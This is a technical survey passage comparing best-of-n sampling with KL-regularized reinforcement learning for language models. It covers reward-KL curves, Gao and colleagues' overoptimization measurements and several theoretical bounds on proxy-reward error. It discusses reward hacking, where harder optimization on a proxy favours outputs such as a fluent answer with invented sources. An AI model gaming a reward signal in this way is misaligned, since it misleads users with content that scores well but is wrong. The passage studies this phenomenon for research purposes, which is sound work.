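In addition to Gao et al., Yang et al. cite two 2023 papers, Mudgal et al. and Eisenstein et al., in which best-of-n matched or beat more elaborate reinforcement learning on the reward-KL curve. These comparisons only rank the methods against each other, so they don't show whether best-of-n is close to optimal or the trained policies are simply far from it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, answered this by estimating the optimal curve. The optimum's gain in expected reward equals the covariance, under the reference model, between the reward and the normalized weight exp(αr)/Z, so they could estimate it from the reference model's samples without any training. The same samples give the optimum's KL divergence, which is α times its expected reward minus log Z. They drew 10,000 answers per prompt but found that fewer than 1,000 were usually enough unless α was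 large.

They tested two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and safely answering prompts that invite harmful answers (the BeaverTails dataset). The reference and reward models were both versions of Pythia-1B, a small open model, for the first task, and both came from Zephyr-7B for the second. They varied n from 1 to 10,000. They measured best-of-n's drift with an estimator from Beirami and colleagues, which corrects the old formula for repeated samples by using the returned answer's probability under the reference model. For PPO and GRPO, they searched widely over hyperparameters and kept the run with the best tradeoff.

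On both tasks, best-of-n was on or near the estimated optimum at every n. PPO and GRPO were well below it at every KL divergence tested and achieved only a fraction of best-of-n's gain.

The agreement at the largest n is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward estimate made from 10,000 samples cannot exceed the highest reward among them, which is what best-of-10,000 returns. This limit hardly matters for n in the tens or hundreds, where the result fits the Gaussian calculation's prediction of a 6 to 8% shortfall on a single prompt. The experiment covers two fairly small models with one reward model each, so it does not rule out tasks that more closely resemble the three-answer example.

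### What the theorem explains

In the experiment, best-of-n succeeds because it is close to the optimum and trained policies are not. The theorem helps explain only why best-of-n is close. Best-of-n can do well on the reward-KL curve without a KL penalty because drawing n samples limits the KL divergence from the original model to at most log n, and choosing the highest-reward sample gains nearly as much reward as that divergence allows. For the sample counts people use, the Gaussian calculation is the better explanation, because it does not need n to grow with output length and it gives the size of the gap between best-of-n and the optimum.

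This theory alone predicts that best-of-n should do slightly worse than reinforcement learning, since the optimum is by definition at least as good. When best-of-n wins, the cause must be in how the reinforcement learning policy was trained. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods, but their experiment does not identify one. For GRPO, part of the reason may be that, as Vojnovic and Yun found, it generally does not target the tilted distribution. PPO with a KL penalty does target it, so its shortfall has to come from the optimization: noisy updates from a limited number of samples, imperfect hyperparameters, or a network that cannot represent the right tilt for every prompt at once. Lemma 2 implies that a policy far below the curve differs substantially from φ\*, so an equivalence between best-of-n and φ\* is not evidence that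 best-of-n behaves like a model trained with PPO in practice.

The reward-KL curve also leaves out the computation needed to generate n answers for every reply, and a company that serves millions of users may accept a worse tradeoff to avoid it. The company could instead train a model to imitate best-of-n. *BOND* (Best-of-N Distillation) does this by moving the model's output distribution toward that of best-of-n, so the trained model needs to generate only one answer per reply. This moves the extra computation back into training, and the trained model may again fall short of best-of-n.

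## Does the equivalence hold up when the reward model is wrong?

The equivalence theorem concerns the reward that both methods maximize. In practice this is a proxy reward, the output of a reward model trained on a limited number of human choices. What people actually want is the gold reward, which the proxy only approximates. Selecting harder on the proxy can lower the gold reward, as a case with three possible answers shows:

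| Answer | Probability under p | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but dull | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Fluent, with invented sources | 0.01 | 2 | −2 |

The reward model overrates the answer with invented sources. That answer is rare, so it seldom appears among the samples when n is small, but best-of-n returns it whenever it does appear.

| n | Proxy reward of best-of-n | Gold reward of best-of-n |
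|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 1.47 | −0.42 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

At first, best-of-n mostly replaces dull answers with good ones, and both rewards rise. The gold reward peaks at n = 7 and then falls, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking. From n = 28 onwards, it is below the reference model's 0.27.

In this example, the KL-regularized RL optimum overoptimizes sooner than best-of-n. Best-of-7 has a KL divergence of 0.87 nats from the reference model. At the same divergence, the optimum has a slightly higher proxy reward (1.04) but a gold reward of only 0.23. Tilting depends on how much the reward model overrates the bad answer, whereas best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Nearly equal proxy rewards therefore don't guarantee nearly equal gold rewards, at least when there are few possible answers.

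### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold rewards.

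With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward over the reference model closely followed

d(α_bon − β_bon d) for best-of-n, and

d(α_RL − β_RL log d) for reinforcement learning.

These α's and β's are fitted constants, unrelated to the tilt α and the penalty β in earlier sections. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

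The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α_bon/(2β_bon), where it equals α_bon²/(4β_bon), and falls to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller model, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

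The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes and still holds water. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which had the highest gold score.

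PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards and later reached a higher peak gold reward. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty affected gold reward much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

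Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps. Random noise in the reward model cannot by itself explain the decline. If the gold reward is Gaussian and the proxy adds independent Gaussian noise to it, selecting on the proxy still raises the gold reward, but more slowly.

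### What the theorem predicts for the gold reward

In the memoryless model, the token frequencies of best-of-n and of the optimum converge to the same distribution. If the gold reward is a sum of per-token rewards, its average per token depends only on those frequencies, so it also converges to the same value for both. If the three answers above were instead the tokens of a very long text, both methods would have a gold reward of 0.23 per token at 0.87 nats per token, and best-of-n would lose its advantage.

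The equivalence implies that best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized reinforcement learning should overoptimize equally at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found different curves for the two methods, so either their trained policies had not reached the optimum or the theorem's assumptions fail for real text.

The trained policies were certainly not optimal, because PPO had less proxy reward than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which would have been impossible if the runs without a penalty had already been optimal.

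Better training might still not have made the gold curves coincide, because the penalized runs came closer to the optimum in proxy reward without a measurable gain in gold reward. The theorem's assumptions also fail, since both reward models were neural networks that scored whole answers, and n did not grow exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed that memory alone does not break the equivalence, but their proof still needs a reward that adds up over neighbouring pieces of text.

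A rough calculation suggests how much the failed assumptions matter. Since best-of-n and the optimum both treat answers with equal proxy rewards alike, their gold rewards depend only on how each method distributes its proxy rewards and on G(t), the average gold reward of the reference model's answers with proxy reward t. Suppose that proxy rewards under the reference model are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that G(t) = at − bt², which rises and then falls. At a KL divergence of d², the optimum's proxy reward has mean √2·d and variance 1, so its gain in gold reward is

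√2·a·d − 2b·d² = d(√2·a − 2b·d).

Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to best-of-n and a different one to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n follows a similar curve in this model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, its gain peaks at 1.41, when n is about 100 and the KL divergence is 3.6 nats. The optimum's gain peaks at 1.25, at 3.1 nats. Best-of-n does slightly better because its proxy rewards vary less, so fewer of its answers land far beyond the point where G starts to fall.

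Based on this calculation, imperfect training is therefore the more likely main reason the curves differ. Even at fixed n and without additive rewards, best-of-n and the optimum overoptimize at roughly similar KL divergences, and the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula probably reflects how PPO drifts. The evidence is limited because the quadratic G was chosen for convenience, not measured.

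G also helps explain why the two methods looked alike when plotted against proxy reward. If a method changes only how often each proxy score occurs, its gold reward is roughly G at its average proxy reward. PPO can also change which answers it gives among those with equal scores, so the two methods may not match exactly.

### How much gold reward can be lost?

Bounds on overoptimization depend heavily on what they assume about the reward model's errors. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound for Gaussian rewards to any reward whose tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². The optimized reward then rises by at most √(2σ²·KL). With somewhat heavier tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to KL.

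To extend this to the gold reward of the KL-regularized RL optimum, Mroueh assumes that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the drift. The gain in gold reward is then at most √(2σ²·KL) − c·KL for some constant c, where the second KL divergence is that of the policy optimized for the gold reward. This bound only partly explains the decline, because the decline is already part of the assumption.

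For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes instead that the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any answer. Then the gold reward never falls more than 2ε below its peak, however large n becomes. But a reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong on a few rare answers, and a larger n makes those answers more likely to appear among the samples.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the gold reward that the optimum loses by using a proxy. Its main feature follows from the tilt, because

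exp(α × proxy) = exp(α × gold) × exp(α × error).

An error in the reward thus has an exponential effect on an answer's probability. In the three-answer example, the proxy overrates the bad answer by 4 points. At α = 2.23, which gives the drift of 0.87 nats, this multiplies the answer's weight by about 7,500. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss grows with the size of the error and as the KL penalty weakens. However, if the same answer is best under both rewards, the loss disappears when the penalty is weak enough, because both rewards then lead to that answer.

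Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging several reward models helps. With k models, the gold reward of the optimal policy approaches what it would be if the policy were optimized for the gold reward itself, and the gap shrinks like 1/√k. The proof requires bounded rewards and independently drawn models whose errors average to zero on every answer. Reward models trained on similar human judgments may share errors, such as overrating long answers, that averaging does not remove. They leave such systematic bias to future work.

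### Is best-of-n optimal with an imperfect reward model?

Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers a proxy whose mean squared error on the reference model's answers is ε², and compares each method's expected gold reward with that of a good target policy. The difficulty of matching the target depends on its coverage C, which is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the target's answers. C is small when the reference model already produces such answers fairly often. In the worst case, every method's expected gold reward falls short of the target's by at least a constant times √C·ε.

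For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the shortfall by

C/n + √n·ε.

The term C/n reflects the risk that no sample is good enough, and it shrinks as n grows. The term √n·ε is the loss from the proxy's errors. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, so it can increase the average error by a factor of at most √n. The sum of the two terms is smallest when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of order C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no choice of n improves on the exponent 2/3. If ε is 0.001 and C is near 1, the best n is about 100 and the shortfall is about 0.01, ten times the theoretical minimum.

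An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a χ² divergence penalty, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than a KL penalty does. An answer's weight then grows linearly with its proxy reward above a threshold, rather than exponentially. The method's shortfall is within a constant factor of the minimum, and its guarantee does not worsen as n grows. In some cases, no penalty strength brings the KL-regularized RL optimum this close to the minimum, so neither it nor best-of-n is optimal by this measure.

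The difference was smaller in experiments. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with the small model Phi-3-Mini as the reference model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method with a tuned penalty left it about the same. With the two largest, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13%. Huang and colleagues suspect the difference was smaller because answers were simply right or wrong. In that case, the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and under their theory best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

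Sriraman and Block argue for best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win rate under the gold reward. They measure the reward model's error by η, the probability that it disagrees with the gold reward about which of two answers sampled from the reference model is better. Up to logarithmic factors, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the target policy's by at most n·η plus the part of the target's probability that exceeds n times the reference model's. With a well-chosen n, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

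Both results can be true because expected reward and win rate measure different losses. Replacing an answer at the 99th percentile of gold reward with one at the 99.9th raises the win rate by less than one percentage point, even if its reward is twice as high. The worst cases in the proof by Huang and colleagues depend on rare answers like this, which greatly affect expected reward but barely affect win rate. Win rate is a natural measure when people choose between two replies, but expected reward is more informative when a few excellent or disastrous answers account for most of the value.

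Overoptimization is still possible when performance is measured by win rate, because n·η grows with n. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing n answers and returning one at random from the n/M with the highest proxy reward, where M is fixed. As n grows, this approaches sampling from the top 1/M of the reference model's answers by proxy reward, so no answer becomes much more than M times as likely as it was under the reference model. They also show that the shortfall in win rate can be far larger with the χ² method than with theirs.

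In the three-answer example, the highest gold reward that each method can reach is:

| Method | Highest gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.27 |
| KL-regularized RL optimum | 0.42 |
| Best-of-n, with n = 7 | 0.71 |
| χ² penalty | 0.81 |
| Random answer from the top 30% | 0.90 |

The example favours cautious methods because its one overrated answer is rare and very bad. The results in the table also depend on tuning each method with the gold reward, which is seldom available in practice.

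*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) varies the degree of caution from prompt to prompt. The method scales proxy rewards to between 0 and 1 and uses the highest-scoring samples to estimate how many answers score near the maximum. When high scores are rare, it weights answers almost exponentially by reward, as the KL-regularized RL optimum does. When many answers score near the maximum, which the paper calls a heavy tail, it moves toward the linear weighting of the χ² method. The paper's analysis suggests that in that case stronger selection gains little proxy reward and mainly increases exposure to the reward model's errors.

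In tests on math, multiple-choice and general instruction-following tasks with n up to 1,024, Hsu and colleagues report higher peak gold rewards than with the χ² method, and no later decline like the one seen with best-of-n. The tail estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples. It also uses only proxy scores, so the method can treat a prompt with many excellent answers the same way as a prompt with many overrated ones.
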